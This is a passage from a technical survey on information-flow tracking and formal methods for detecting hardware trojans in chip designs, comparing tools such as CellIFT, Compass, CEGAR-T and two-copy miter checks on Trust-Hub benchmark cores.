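The first part passes on the taint of the selected input. The second part taints the output when the select line is tainted, unless both data inputs are untainted and equal. The same rule handles implicit flows. In the earlier example, where `key[0]` determines whether `led` becomes 1, the data inputs are the constants 1 and 0. Because they differ, `led` is tainted even when it stays at 0.

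Ardeshiricham, Hu, Marxen and Kastner introduced RTLIFT in 2017. It attaches tracking rules, in precise and conservative versions, to the operators in Verilog source. The survey, which Ardeshiricham co-wrote, describes handling nested `if`, `case` and loop statements as the main difficulty. It reports that verification performance improves by about an order of magnitude over gate-level tracking. Timing flows are also easier to isolate in the source, because they appear as register updates with tainted conditions. According to SemiWiki, the same San Diego group had earlier turned gate-level tracking into a commercial product through Tortuga Logic, later renamed Cycuity.

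CellIFT, which Solt, Gras and Razavi published in 2022, also attaches rules to larger units, in this case cells such as adders and multiplexers. Its rules are exact for each cell but may not be exact for the whole design, because the outputs of two cells that share an input can be correlated, and the next cell's rule treats them as independent.

### Choosing where to be precise

A tool can also use cheaper rules on purpose. Tai, Hu and colleagues, in *A Simplifying Logic Approach for Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, simplified the AND rule by ignoring the value of one or both inputs. The synthesis tool they used gives area and delay without units:

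| Rule for AND | Area | Delay | False alarm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A·b + B·a + a·b | 7 | 3.0 | never |
| b + B·a | 5 | 2.0 | only B is tainted and A = 0 |
| a + A·b | 5 | 2.0 | only A is tainted and B = 0 |
| a + b | 4 | 1.9 | either of the above |

For an eight-input AND gate, the reported area is 1,082 for the exact rule and 12 for the simplest. The first figure overstates the area an exact rule needs. A chain of seven two-input AND gates computes the same function, and their separate shadow rules together are exact because no input is used twice. At an area of 7 each, these rules would need only 49. The figure of 1,082 probably reflects a poor starting formula that the synthesis software failed to simplify.

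Simpler taint rules remain sound because they only add taint, but they suit only the parts of a design where the extra alarms are acceptable. *Compass* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a branch predictor as an example. If a processor is supposed to keep secrets out of the predictor altogether, one taint bit for the whole module is enough, because any taint there is already a violation. The reorder buffer, which holds instructions in progress, needs finer tracking because it mixes secret and public data.

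Compass looks for a suitable mixture of coarse and precise tracking by trial and error. It starts with one taint bit per module and the crudest rules, and a model checker searches for a run in which the observed signal becomes tainted. Compass then tests whether changing the secret in that run changes the signal. If not, it traces the false taint back from the signal to a cell whose rule let it through, and an engineer replaces that rule with a more precise one. This repeats until Compass proves the property, finds a real leak or runs out of time. On four open-source processors, CellIFT's shadow logic increased the gate count by 293 per cent on average, while Compass's mixture increased it by 46 per cent.

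*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the remaining manual step, this time for simulation. Its tool, CEGAR-T, uses one taint bit for each word and starts every cell with the rule that any tainted input taints the output. It then runs random tests and, when one taints the observed signal, repeats that test with exact rules for every cell. If the taint persists, a SAT solver looks for a second run with the same public inputs and a different value on the signal.

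CEGAR-T responds to a false alarm with a repair that covers more than the test that raised it. Suppose an AND cell with the rule a + b was marked when only A was tainted and B was 0. CEGAR-T finds every public value that would block the flow under that pattern of taints and changes the rule to b + B·a. The new rule is exact whenever A alone is tainted and gives the same results as before in the other cases. When several cells could be repaired to stop the same alarm, as is often the case, a Max-SAT solver, which finds the solution of a formula with the lowest total penalty, picks the smallest set. CEGAR-T can do this for the whole run at once or for one clock cycle at a time. Solving for the whole run repaired fewer cells but timed out on the three largest processors, so the main results use the cycle-by-cycle method.

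The processors were Ibex, Rocket and four sizes of BOOM, all open-source. The source was the data in the register file, and the observation was the signal that marks an instruction as complete, which stands in for timing. The tests used only instructions that should take the same time whatever their data. After 60,000 short tests for refinement, Fan and colleagues froze the rules and ran 200,000 longer ones. The averages below are multiples of the original design without shadow logic:

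| Shadow logic | Cells | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| CellIFT, one taint per bit | 5.64 | 34.65 |
| CellIFT, one taint per word | 4.99 | 6.16 |
| crudest rules, one taint per word | not given | 67.17 |
| CEGAR-T, one cycle at a time | 1.42 | 1.79 |

The crudest rules are the slowest overall, because checking false alarms took more than 70 per cent of the time. After refinement there were at most two false alarms per processor in the 200,000 tests. CEGAR-T needed few repairs to achieve this, refining 751 of the 136,000 cells in the largest BOOM. On the smallest, nearly all the repairs were to multiplexers that had been passing taint from unselected inputs.

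Much of the nineteenfold speedup comes from the simpler change of tracking one taint per word instead of one per bit. This alone makes simulation 5.6 times as fast, and the refinement contributes a further factor of 3.4. But in the masking example above, word-level tracking would taint all of `y`, along with any later logic that used only its top bit, even though that bit is always 0. Refining the rules cannot fix this. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the problem for masks and packed fields but did not run into it in their tests.

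The baseline's slowdown also depends on the set-up. CellIFT slowed simulation about 35-fold here and 4.5-fold in the Compass experiments, which used ordinary benchmark programs and partly different processors. The nineteenfold gain may therefore not hold for other designs and tests.

Neither tool repairs false alarms caused by correlated signals. Compass requires the engineer to write a custom rule for them, and CEGAR-T uses its SAT check to dismiss them. A Princeton senior thesis, *Advancing Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (2026), proposes a refinement loop that accounts for signals that branch and later reconverge.

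### Proof, simulation and monitoring

Shadow logic is ordinary circuitry, so an engineer can give the shadowed design to a model checker, simulate it or have it manufactured. How much assurance an untainted output provides depends on which of these the engineer chose. One example is the hidden line discussed earlier, which puts `key[0]` on an encryption core's status pin when `pt` equals `MAGIC`, and `ready` otherwise.

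In a proof, the engineer taints the key, leaves the plaintext public and asks the model checker whether the taint of `status` can ever be 1. The checker finds the run in which `pt` equals `MAGIC`, just as it would with a miter. If it proves that the taint is always 0, no run of the design leaks the key through `status`. An alarm may be false, but a two-copy check on the same run can determine whether the flow is real. If the policy permits a flow, such as from the key to the ciphertext, the engineer has to clear the taint by hand, which leaves the same gap as cutting the design does in a miter.

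Tracking can make proofs much faster. Yang and colleagues checked Sodor, a small two-stage processor, for leaks of secret data. The proof took 23 hours with two copies of the processor, 1.6 hours with CellIFT, and 5 minutes with Compass, including refinement. CellIFT was surprisingly fast, since its shadow logic is larger than a second copy of the processor would be. One possible reason is that the inductive invariant is simpler: it can be a condition that certain registers are untainted, whereas the two-copy miter needs a relation between two sets of values. None of the methods completed a proof on the larger processors. Compass extended the checked range for Rocket from 41 cycles to 159, but all three methods stopped at 29 cycles for ProSpeCT.

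If the pin stays untainted in a simulation test, that result holds for every value of the key, by the earlier argument, but only for the public inputs tried. With exact rules, the multiplexer in the hidden line passes on the taint of `ready` until `pt` equals `MAGIC`. If `MAGIC` has 128 bits, random tests will not find it, so the trojan goes unnoticed.

With the crudest rule, however, `status` is tainted in the first test because one of the multiplexer's inputs is tainted. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend conservative tracking in their survey as a quick way to find leaks that occur only under rare conditions. But harmless logic causes the same alarm, such as a debug port that has a path to sensitive memory but is permanently disabled. Refining the rules to remove false alarms, as in the 2026 work on efficiency, can also hide a trojan. CEGAR-T would correctly class the alarm in the first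 test as false, because no key bit reached the pin, and would then refine the multiplexer's rule, removing the only sign of the trojan. That is reasonable when the aim is to find accidental leaks with well-chosen tests. A buyer looking for a hidden trigger would do better to keep the early alarms and inspect them, or to use a model checker.

Gate-level information-flow tracking was originally meant to monitor a chip from inside while it runs. Tiwari and colleagues built a processor on an FPGA with shadow logic for every bit. It needed 70 per cent more area than the same processor without tracking, and the clock slowed only from 131 to 129 MHz. Most of the overhead was in the software. A branch on tainted data taints the program counter, and then everything the processor does afterwards, so Tiwari and colleagues removed conditional jumps, fixed the number of times each loop runs, and restricted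 how programs compute memory addresses. AES encryption took about 1.08 million instructions, compared with 12,800 on a conventional processor, because every table lookup had to step through the whole table.

They did not consider untrusted hardware components, and a monitor offers limited protection against those. If the buyer generates the shadow logic from the purchased source, it covers the trojan's gates too, and the alarm goes off when the key reaches the pin. With exact rules, the alarm goes off only after the trigger has fired in a deployed chip, so the chip must also be able to block the output in time. Logic that a foundry adds to the layout has no shadow logic.

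## Detecting trojans with information-flow tracking

A trojan that steals a key has to move it somewhere, and shadow logic can trace that movement. In 2016, Hu and colleagues used gate-level information-flow tracking to search for trojans, and they said they were the first to do so.

The buyer first synthesises the purchased core into a netlist. A program then adds the matching shadow logic to each gate, which took at most about three seconds for the designs tested. Next the buyer writes a property about the taint bits, and a standard commercial tool tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the core contains no trojan that violates that property. If it fails, the tool returns a counterexample. The buyer simulates the shadowed design under the counterexample's conditions to see what the trojan does, then follows the taint back from the output towards the key.

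### Two properties for an encryption core

Hu and colleagues give two model properties:

| Requirement | Tainted inputs | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The key always reaches the ciphertext | the key only | the ciphertext is always tainted |
| Nothing overwrites the key register | everything except the key | the key register is never tainted |

Unlike most information-flow properties, the ciphertext property requires a flow, from the key to the ciphertext. If the key stops affecting the ciphertext, something has probably replaced it. Shadow logic may add taint where there is no real flow, but it never misses a real one, so a counterexample to this property is a run in which the key has no effect on the ciphertext. A proof is weaker evidence, because the ciphertext may be marked as tainted even in a run where the key no longer affects it.

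The result of checking the key-register property depends on whether the engineer marks control signals as tainted. Many cores load the key when a start signal rises. If the engineer taints that signal, the register becomes tainted even in a trojan-free core, because the signal determines when the register changes. If the engineer leaves it untainted, a trojan could count start signals and then overwrite the key with a built-in constant. Neither the count nor the constant depends on a tainted input, so the register would stay untainted. The ciphertext property could still catch this trojan.

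### AES-T1700: a leak behind a 128-bit counter

The trojan in AES-T1700 sits beside a normal AES core. It consists of a 128-bit counter, a shift register and a modulator that drives an extra output named `Antena` (the spelling in the source). When the counter reaches its limit, the trojan copies the key into the shift register and then sends it out one bit at a time as a modulated radio signal. Hu and colleagues say the trojan triggers after 2¹²⁹ − 1 successive encryptions, although a 128-bit counter reaches its maximum after 2¹²⁸ − 1.

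They tainted the key, left the other inputs untainted, and found that both the ciphertext and `Antena` could become tainted. A tainted ciphertext is normal, so they used a SAT solver to try to prove that `Antena` is never tainted. The proof failed, but the solver covered only the logic between registers and could assign the registers any values, so the failure might have depended on a state that the core never reaches.

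In the solver's solution, the shift register was the only register that could carry taint. Hu and colleagues therefore used Questa Formal, a commercial verification tool, to try to prove that the shift register stays untainted. This proof also failed, when `Tj_Trig`, the output of the trojan's trigger, was 1.

The tool cannot have stepped through 2¹²⁸ encryptions to reach this result. Hu and colleagues call `Tj_Trig` a control point, which suggests that the tool could set it freely. If so, the failed proof shows that the key leaks if the trigger fires, but not that the trigger can fire. Letting the tool set the trigger is a reasonable choice for a buyer, since an attacker will deliberately build triggers that a tool cannot reach. The drawback is an occasional alarm about a state that can never occur. Nahiyan and colleagues defeated a bounded check with a delay of 2²⁰ cycles, and they argue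 that gate-level tracking has the same weakness. This would be true of a search that starts at reset, but it does not seem to apply to how Hu and colleagues found this trojan.

Hu and colleagues then simulated the shadowed core with the trigger forced on. `Antena` toggled in two phases of the modulator, but its taint bit was 1 in only one of them. In that phase the output sent 0, 0 and 1, the lowest three bits of the key. The activity in the other phase carried no information about the key. An engineer could not have determined from the output values alone which activity carried key bits. A longer simulation would have shown all 128 bits leaving the chip.

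The antenna is one of the added ports that Krieg objects to, so a careful engineer might have suspected it without a proof. Information-flow tracking also identifies the path from the key to the port and the condition that activates it.

### RSA-T400: a replaced key and an accidental leak

The trojan in BasicRSA-T400 needs no extra port. RSA encrypts a message m by computing mᵉ mod n, where the exponent e is part of the key. After a counter reaches a set value, the trojan replaces e with an exponent chosen by the attacker, and from then on only the attacker can decrypt the output. In *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks*, Slayback (2015) identifies the replacement exponent as the constant `0x009ADD0A`.

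The key-register property would be the natural choice here, but the buyer may not know which registers hold the key. Hu and colleagues worked from the ports instead. Every key bit should affect every digit of the ciphertext, so they tainted individual key bits and used Questa Formal to try to prove that the ciphertext is always tainted when it is valid. The proof failed, and they concluded that the trojan had replaced the key.

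An engineer should check the counterexample before drawing that conclusion. If the message is 1, the ciphertext is 1 whatever the exponent, so a clean core's output does not depend on the key. Even an exact tracker would report this as a violation. Excluding such messages, or confirming that the counterexample does not use one, would rule out this explanation.

The same analysis showed that taint from the key could reach the output that signals a finished ciphertext. Hu and colleagues investigated and found that the encryption time depends on the key. They had not been looking for this design flaw, which was not part of the trojan.

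### Results on eleven designs

Hu and colleagues tested eleven infected designs from Trust-Hub and report violations in all of them:

| Design | Payload | Trigger | Proof time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T100 | key through a CDMA channel | always on | 408 |
| AES-T1000 | key through a CDMA channel | one input value | 409 |
| AES-T1100 | key through a CDMA channel | input sequence | 406 |
| AES-T1200 | key through a CDMA channel | counter | 410 |
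| AES-T400 | key through a radio signal | one input value | 404 |
| AES-T1600 | key through a radio signal | input sequence | 397 |
| AES-T1700 | key through a radio signal | counter | 411 |
| RSA-T100 | key through the ciphertext | one input value | 319 |
| RSA-T200 | replaces the key to disable encryption | one input value | 336 |
| RSA-T300 | key through the ciphertext | counter | 991 |
| RSA-T400 | replaces the key to expose the plaintext | counter | 841 |

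The AES times differ by less than 4 per cent, although the triggers range from none to a 128-bit counter. This is consistent with the tool not having to reach the trigger. All eleven designs are infected, so the times are for proofs that failed. A buyer with a clean core has to wait for a proof to succeed, which can take much longer. The table also does not show how often clean cores would raise false alarms.

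CDMA (code-division multiple access) is a radio technique that spreads each bit over a pseudo-random sequence. Trust-Hub calls these payloads covert channels. The method excludes physical side channels but still found these payloads, because the key leaves the digital logic through an ordinary output. According to Slayback, the payload XORs eight key bits with eight bits from a pseudo-random generator and puts each result on eight wires of an added port. An observer who does not know the sequence sees something like noise, but the port is still tainted because an XOR gate always passes taint.

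These four designs are also easier to detect than their triggers suggest. In AES-T1000, the trigger only controls whether the pseudo-random generator advances, so the key bits are already on the port, XORed with a fixed pattern, before the trigger fires. Hu and colleagues say that in all four designs the XOR gates let the taint bypass the trigger. Ordinary simulation of the shadowed core should therefore have been enough to expose the leak.

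The method would miss a payload that leaks data through physical effects rather than a port. AES-T2000 and AES-T2100 copy the key into an internal shift register, and the attacker reads it from the register's power consumption. Nahiyan and colleagues checked both with Cadence's JasperGold Security Path Verification, a commercial tool that also searches for taint that can travel from a source to a destination. They found no path from a key bit to any output port.

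Hu and colleagues also exclude trojans that deny service or degrade performance, because they assume the attacker mainly wants information. A trojan can stop the core without moving the key anywhere. Even the ciphertext property would hold, since it applies only when the ciphertext is valid and a stopped core never produces a valid one. A trojan that adds the same delay to every encryption would also pass, because the delay does not depend on the key.

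### Finding flows with manufacturing-test software

In 2017 Nahiyan and colleagues replaced shadow logic with automatic test pattern generation (ATPG), software that chip companies already use to find manufacturing defects. ATPG searches for inputs that make a circuit with a wire stuck at 0 or 1 produce a visibly different result from a working circuit. Nahiyan and colleagues treat a wire carrying a key bit as if it might have these faults. If ATPG can detect both faults at a register, the key bit can influence that register.

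Most chips have scan chains, which connect the registers in series so that a tester can load and read them directly. When every register is in a chain, the software can follow the key only as far as the first registers it reaches. Without scan chains, it has to search through long sequences of inputs, which is usually too hard. The solution was to change the chains during the analysis:

1. Put every register in a scan chain and find the ones that the key reaches first.
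2. Remove those registers from the chain, so that the key can pass through them.
3. Test the next layer of registers, and repeat until the key reaches the outputs or the software finds no further flow.

Since the software can load the remaining registers with any values, a long trigger adds very little to its running time. AES-T1100 took 362.9 seconds, and the version with the added delay took 364.5 seconds.

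The output is a list of every place the key can reach, most of them legitimate. To pick out a separate leakage circuit, Nahiyan and colleagues look for registers that the key reaches but that do not feed the ciphertext. This rule marked 16 of 42 places in AES-T100 and one of 35 in AES-T2000. It needed no power analysis to catch the AES-T2000 trojan, which leaks through power consumption. For a leak through the ciphertext port, they look for a path with far fewer gates than the real encryption. This exposed the trojans in RSA-T100 and RSA-T300.

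The method detected all twelve trojans that leak secrets, taking 1.5 to 365 seconds for one key bit. Running the search backwards from a protected register, to find what can change it, exposed another six trojans in at most 212 seconds each. In the microcontroller PIC-T100, for example, the search found a counter that takes over the program-memory address when the count reaches 100.

It can also examine a design after a contractor has added test circuitry. Gate-level tracking has trouble with such designs because a tainted register in a scan chain can taint every register after it. Turning scan mode off for the proof avoids this but hides trojans that act in that mode. The backward search found the trojan in s35932-T100, which switches on part of a scan chain during normal operation.

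An attacker who knows the two rules could probably evade them. A leakage register would look legitimate if it also had a connection to the ciphertext, even one that almost never has an effect. The attacker could also lengthen a short path by adding logic that scrambles the key reversibly, then undo the scrambling afterwards. Nahiyan and colleagues argue that synthesis would remove redundant logic added to lengthen a path, but scrambling logic is not redundant, so synthesis has to preserve its function.

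The software may also stop searching before it finds a flow, so finding none does not always prove that none exists. Nahiyan and colleagues acknowledge this but think an attacker would have little to gain from a leak that deep in the circuit. They do not test that claim, and a patient attacker might well accept a slow leak. ATPG cannot handle latches or registers that it cannot control, though their tool warns the user about them.

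### An automated checker built on Z3

Both methods still leave the engineer to run several tools and interpret the results. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Gate-Level Information Leakage Using Z3* (2020), automated more of the work with Z3, a solver from Microsoft that extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other kinds of data. Their program reads a netlist and writes two sets of constraints. F describes the original gates and I their shadow logic. The engineer then supplies P, which taints the secret input, leaves the other inputs untainted and requires a chosen output to be tainted. Z3 looks for a solution to

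F ∧ I ∧ P.

If there is no solution, taint cannot reach the output.

Zhang and colleagues inserted a small trojan into each of 22 circuits, which had between 6 and 100,985 gates, and the program found every trojan. Checking took 94 milliseconds for the smallest circuit and about five minutes for the largest. In a circuit of 160 gates, the program listed 167 separate paths from the secret input to the trojan's output.

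These results are little evidence that the method would detect an unknown trojan in a purchased core. All the trojans followed the same template, and the property specified the outputs that the trojan affected. None of the circuits had registers, so the trojans could not use counters or input sequences. Every circuit also contained a leak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 can take much longer when there is none, because it has to rule out every possibility. They propose stopping it after a time limit, but the buyer would then have no proof that the core is free of leaks.

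Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Gate-Level Information Leakage Detection Framework of Sequential Circuit Using Z3*, extended the program to circuits with registers. The engineer divides the source code at its registers by hand, and the program connects the pieces so that the outputs of one clock cycle become the inputs of the next. They tested it on three infected circuits that each perform a single round of AES and have about 6,900 gates. Checking each one took about 54 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the constraints, and Z3 needed only 26 seconds to find the leak. Because every clock cycle needs its own copy of the constraints, this approach seems unsuited to a trigger that waits for thousands of cycles.

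### Leaks through the ciphertext alone

The trojan RSA-T100 outputs the secret exponent instead of the ciphertext when the input equals `0x44444444`. If the engineer taints the whole key, the output port is tainted both before and after the trigger fires, because normal ciphertext also depends on the key. Nahiyan and colleagues therefore say that gate-level tracking cannot tell the leak from normal encryption.

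Hu and colleagues nevertheless list RSA-T100 and RSA-T300 as detected. They do not say which property they used, but the one for RSA-T400 could work. Suppose the engineer taints a single key bit and requires all 32 bits of the ciphertext to be tainted. When the trojan outputs the exponent, the tainted key bit appears in only one position, so the other 31 bits are untainted. The property fails even though the key is allowed to reach the ciphertext.

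A more careful attacker could satisfy this requirement by encrypting the key under a second key built into the trojan. Every output bit would then depend on every bit of the original key. The engineer could add a requirement that the plaintext also affects the ciphertext. But the attacker could XOR the key with the plaintext, encrypt the result, and recover the key from any message whose plaintext is known.

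Adding more requirements of this kind would not solve the problem, because a correct ciphertext depends on the same inputs. As with any declassified output, the property writer needs a functional proof that the core releases only correct ciphertexts, which requires a complete specification of the cipher and of how the core uses it. The buyer may not have this specification for a supplier's proprietary cipher, and would then need a method that works without a property describing the payload, such as comparing two copies of the same design.

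## Finding trojans by comparing two copies of the same design

A trojan with a delayed trigger makes a chip behave differently once the trigger fires. If a buyer could run two copies of the design on the same inputs, one before the trigger fires and one after, a difference in their behaviour would expose the trojan, whatever its payload. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) turned this comparison into a proof method for RTL. The method needs no golden model, no specification of what the design computes and no list of payloads.

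The circuit is a two-copy miter in which all the inputs are equal, including the key, but the starting states may differ. The solver can therefore choose starting states in which a trojan is triggered in one copy and dormant in the other. A noninterference check instead starts both copies in the same state and lets one input, such as the key, differ.

### Designs that forget earlier jobs

The comparison is useful only if a clean design gives equal results from different starting states. Singh, Lonsing and colleagues (2020), in *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators*, defined a class of designs that do. An accelerator is a block that performs a few fixed functions, such as encryption, on behalf of a processor. It is non-interfering if the result for a given input does not depend on any other input, earlier or later. Write R(h, x) for the result of job x after a history h of earlier jobs.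 The definition then requires

R(h, x) = R(h′, x) for every job x and all histories h and h′.

The term "non-interfering" resembles noninterference, and the ideas are related, with the earlier jobs as the source and the present result as the observation. A non-interfering accelerator can still contain thousands of registers. An AES core can have many encryptions in progress at once and be non-interfering, as long as they do not affect each other. *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an interfering encryption core. It has one command to store a key and another to encrypt data, so its ciphertext depends on an earlier command.

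Singh and colleagues designed their method, A-QED, to find design mistakes. It searches for a sequence of jobs in which the same input occurs twice and gives two different results. In one example, the designer of an accelerator forgot to connect one of its four input buffers to the signal that pauses the circuit. A pause at the wrong moment makes that buffer drop an input, and the accelerator returns the result for a later input instead. A-QED finds such errors without a golden model because it compares the design with itself at another time. However, it searches only a fixed number of cycles from reset, so it would miss a trojan that activates later.

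### From a bounded search to any starting state

*System, method and computer-accessible medium for security verification*, a New York University patent, describes a bounded search for trojans. One of its properties requires a critical register, such as the key register, to change only as the specification permits. Memory limits how many cycles the search can cover. With 16 gigabytes, the model checker covered more than 11,000 cycles of one random-number generator but only a few hundred cycles of two others that had more registers. It could not reach the trigger of AES-T900, which fires after about 2¹²⁸ cycles.

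The patent offers no guarantee past the bound. It suggests resetting the chip before that many cycles have passed, which would reduce throughput by less than 1 per cent. This would stop a trojan whose counter returns to 0 at every reset, but an attacker could avoid this by not connecting the counter to the reset line. A checker that lets such a register start at any value would find this trojan at once. But in one set-up the patent describes, all uninitialised registers start at 0, so the check would miss the trojan and the resets would not stop it.

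Duque Antón and colleagues avoid the bound with interval property checking, which covers a short stretch of time but lets the stretch begin in any state. For a single clock cycle, the solver looks for a solution to

Step(u₀, x, u₁) ∧ Step(v₀, x, v₁) ∧ F(u₁) ≠ F(v₁),

where u and v are the states of the two copies, x is their shared input and F stands for the signals under comparison. Unlike the formula for bounded model checking, this one has no Init condition to tie the search to reset. If it has no solution, the signals agree after one cycle from every pair of starting states, including all the pairs that the design could reach in a century of use. Whatever sequence of inputs a trigger waits for, that sequence leaves the design in some state, and the proof has already covered it. A counter that needs 2¹²⁸ encryptions is no harder than one that needs four, since the solver simply sets the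 counter to its last value.

Ganesan and Nuthakki (2019), in *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification*, measured how much the starting state matters in a related check for processors. They put 156 trojans into a simple processor and 195 into a larger one that executes instructions out of order. A bounded check from one fixed state found 15 per cent of the trojans in the simple processor and 9 per cent in the larger one. When the solver could choose the starting state, subject to a few constraints, the check found every trojan, and no counterexample was longer than eight clock cycles.

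The solver can raise false alarms by starting from states that the design can never reach. Ganesan and Nuthakki describe a memory that stores a parity bit with each word. The solver can start with a word of all zeros and a parity bit of 1, read the word back and report an error, although no series of writes could produce that combination. Many non-interfering accelerators are less prone to this problem because new inputs soon overwrite the starting state.

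### One clock cycle at a time

A single property covering a whole encryption would require the solver to follow both copies from input to output. Duque Antón and colleagues divide it into properties that each cover one cycle. A program first traces the connections in the source code, starting from the inputs, and sorts the registers and outputs by the fewest cycles an input needs to reach them. Let F₁ be the group that an input can reach in one cycle, F₂ the group that takes two, and so on. The properties are then:

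- if the inputs are equal now, F₁ is equal one cycle later (the init property)
- if F₁ is equal now, F₂ is equal one cycle later (fanout property 1)
- if F₂ is equal now, F₃ is equal one cycle later (fanout property 2)

The series continues until the program finds no new signals. In each property, any register not included in the "if" part may hold different values in the two copies.

AES-T2500 shows how a trojan breaks the chain. It has a 4-bit counter that starts at reset, and the fourth bit of the counter flips the last bit of the ciphertext. Reduced to its essentials, the code is:

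```
if (reset) count <= 0;
else       count <= count + 1;

assign out = {good[127:1], good[0] ^ count[3]};
```

Here `good` is the correct ciphertext. The early properties hold because the trojan does not touch the first stages of the encryption. Fanout property 21 covers the ciphertext output. It assumes that the preceding stage is equal in both copies, but it does not mention `count`, which no input can reach, so the solver can start one counter at 7 and the other at 0. One cycle later they hold 8 and 1. The fourth bit is then 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, so the two ciphertexts differ in their last bit. The counterexample shows the faulty output and the register that causes the difference. The same argument holds for a 128-bit counter.

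The AES-T2500 trojan is not well hidden. The fourth bit of a 4-bit counter is 1 for half of all cycles, so anyone who compared a few dozen outputs with the AES standard would notice the error. The two-copy check is more impressive because it finds the error without a specification of what AES should compute.

Duque Antón and colleagues present a proof that the one-cycle properties fail exactly when the undivided property fails. A buyer relies on one half of this, that the division misses nothing, and that half holds. If the two copies first disagree at some signal in Fₖ₊₁, they still agreed on Fₖ one cycle earlier, so that moment is itself a counterexample to fanout property k. The other half does not seem to hold in general. Suppose two registers in F₁ load an input bit and its inverse:

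```
p <= in;
q <= ~in;
z <= p & q & x;
```

After one cycle `p` and `q` are always opposite, so `z` then becomes 0 whatever `x` is, and the undivided property holds. But fanout property 1 requires only that `p` and `q` each have the same value in both copies. The solver can set both signals to 1, give `x` a different value in each copy and report a difference in `z`. Dividing the property can therefore add false alarms, but it cannot cause a trojan to be missed.

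### Where a payload could hide

Duque Antón and colleagues argue by cases that their method finds every sequential trojan, that is, every trojan whose trigger has memory. The payload may affect a register or output that the inputs can reach, only signals that the inputs cannot reach, or no register or output at all.

For a payload on a path from the inputs, the solver must find a pair of starting states in which the trojan is active in only one copy. Such a pair exists if the trigger has its own register. AES-T1400, for example, waits for four plaintexts in order and then shifts key bits into a register to raise the chip's power consumption. The init property fails, and the counterexample shows different contents in the two shift registers. The trigger's state machine alone would make the property fail, because it reads the plaintext and stores the number of matches so far. In effect, the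 method checks for memory of earlier jobs, harmful or not.

This part of the argument can go wrong when an engineer repairs a false alarm. A property may fail because a signal depends on a register that another property has already proved equal in both copies. Duque Antón and colleagues then reorder the proofs and add that register's equality to the "if" part of the failing property. But a trojan's trigger could use the design's own pipeline as its memory, for example by watching two stages of an AES core and firing when two particular messages are in progress at once. Both stages are legitimate registers that hold equal values when the copies receive equal inputs. An engineer who mechanically added them to the "if" part would make the trojan fire in both copies, and the comparison would miss it. The first counterexample would still show a ciphertext that depends on a message other than its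 own, which a careful reader should recognise as wrong.

In AES-T1900, a counter runs from reset and eventually starts logic that drains the battery. No path leads from the plaintext or key to the counter or this logic, so every one-cycle property succeeds. The method's last step is a coverage check that lists the registers and outputs that appear in none of the properties, and the trojan's registers are among them. This check needs no solver, only the record of which signals the program reached.

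An attacker could try to keep the registers off the list by connecting them to an input. A property would then cover them and fail, because their contents would still depend on how long the chip had been running. But legitimate logic can also end up on the list. Some encryption cores contain a random-number generator that runs from reset without any input, and a trojan might be mistaken for part of it.

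Duque Antón and colleagues conclude that a payload that affects no register or output has no security consequences visible at RTL. This seems hasty, because a timer could switch on a loop of inverters that toggles continuously, wasting power and heating the chip without driving any register. The method would probably still catch this trojan, because the timer consists of registers, which would either fail a property or turn up in the coverage check. The trigger therefore supports the claim of completeness better than the payload does, because a sequential trojan has to store its progress somewhere.

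### Results on 28 infected accelerators

Duque Antón and colleagues tested the accelerators on Trust-Hub, apart from three with combinational trojans. The remaining 28 designs were 25 versions of AES and three of RSA, and the method detected the trojan in each:

| Payload | Designs | Check that exposed the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| leak through power consumption | 12 | init property |
| leak through leakage current | 3 | init property |
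| leak through a radio signal | 3 | init property |
| secret data on output pins | 2 | init property |
| denial of service | 4 | init property (3), coverage check (1) |
| flipped ciphertext bit | 4 | fanout property |

The leakage-current designs include AES-T2000 and AES-T2100, in which a commercial information-flow tool had found no path from the key to any output. The two-copy method does not need such a path because the payload's shift register is one of the signals the method compares.

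The first row includes AES-T100, which Hu and colleagues list as always on. Its payload mixes key bits with the state of a pseudo-random generator. That state can start out different in the two copies, which is enough to fail the init property even without a trigger. An always-on leak with no stored state would behave the same in both copies.

Each property took 1 to 3 seconds to check on a desktop computer and used less than a gigabyte of memory. A clean AES core needs at least 22 properties, so a complete proof should take about a minute. Duque Antón and colleagues proved the trojan-free AES designs secure against sequential trojans with no false alarms. This is stronger evidence for the method than detection alone, because a tool that rejected every design would also have caught all 28 trojans.

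RSA was slightly harder. Trust-Hub had no clean version, so they removed the trojans by hand and proved the result clean after resolving two false alarms. They also tried a UART, a serial-port controller with more complicated control logic. The method found its trojan but raised three false alarms. Some disappeared when they repeated the proof using an equality already established elsewhere. For others, an engineer had to inspect the counterexample, decide that the data the register kept from earlier work was harmless, and assume the register equal in both copies. Each such assumption excludes cases where the register differs between the copies, so any trigger that depends only on that register will fire in both copies or in neither.

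Popryho and colleagues name four obstacles to formal trojan detection on industrial blocks: growth in the number of states, the work of writing properties, reliance on a golden model, and difficulty tracing a failed proof to particular gates. For a non-interfering core, the two-copy method largely removes the last three. The results give less evidence about how the method handles large or varied designs, because nearly all the designs implement the same cipher.

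### Triggers that fire in both copies

If a trigger is combinational, meaning it has no memory, and depends on the inputs, both copies receive the trigger value at the same time and activate the payload, so the comparison finds no difference. RSA-T100, whose trigger is a single message value, works this way. It is not among the 28 designs and is presumably one of the three that Duque Antón and colleagues left out.

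They leave combinational trojans to other methods. A-QED has an equivalent gap, since it misses an input that always gives the same wrong result. Singh and colleagues address this by adding a check that runs each possible input once from reset and compares the result with a specification. A solver can find the trigger value directly in such a check, as it did for the 4-bit counter, but the check requires a specification, which A-QED otherwise does not need.

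Comparing two copies can also miss a trojan when both start in the same state. Ganesan and Nuthakki examined S²QED, an earlier method that compares two copies of a processor whose registers start with matching values. A trojan that fires when all the general-purpose registers hold the same number affects both copies equally, so S²QED would miss it. For a processor with sixteen 32-bit registers, they counted at least 17 billion variants of such trojans.

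### Stored weights and accumulators

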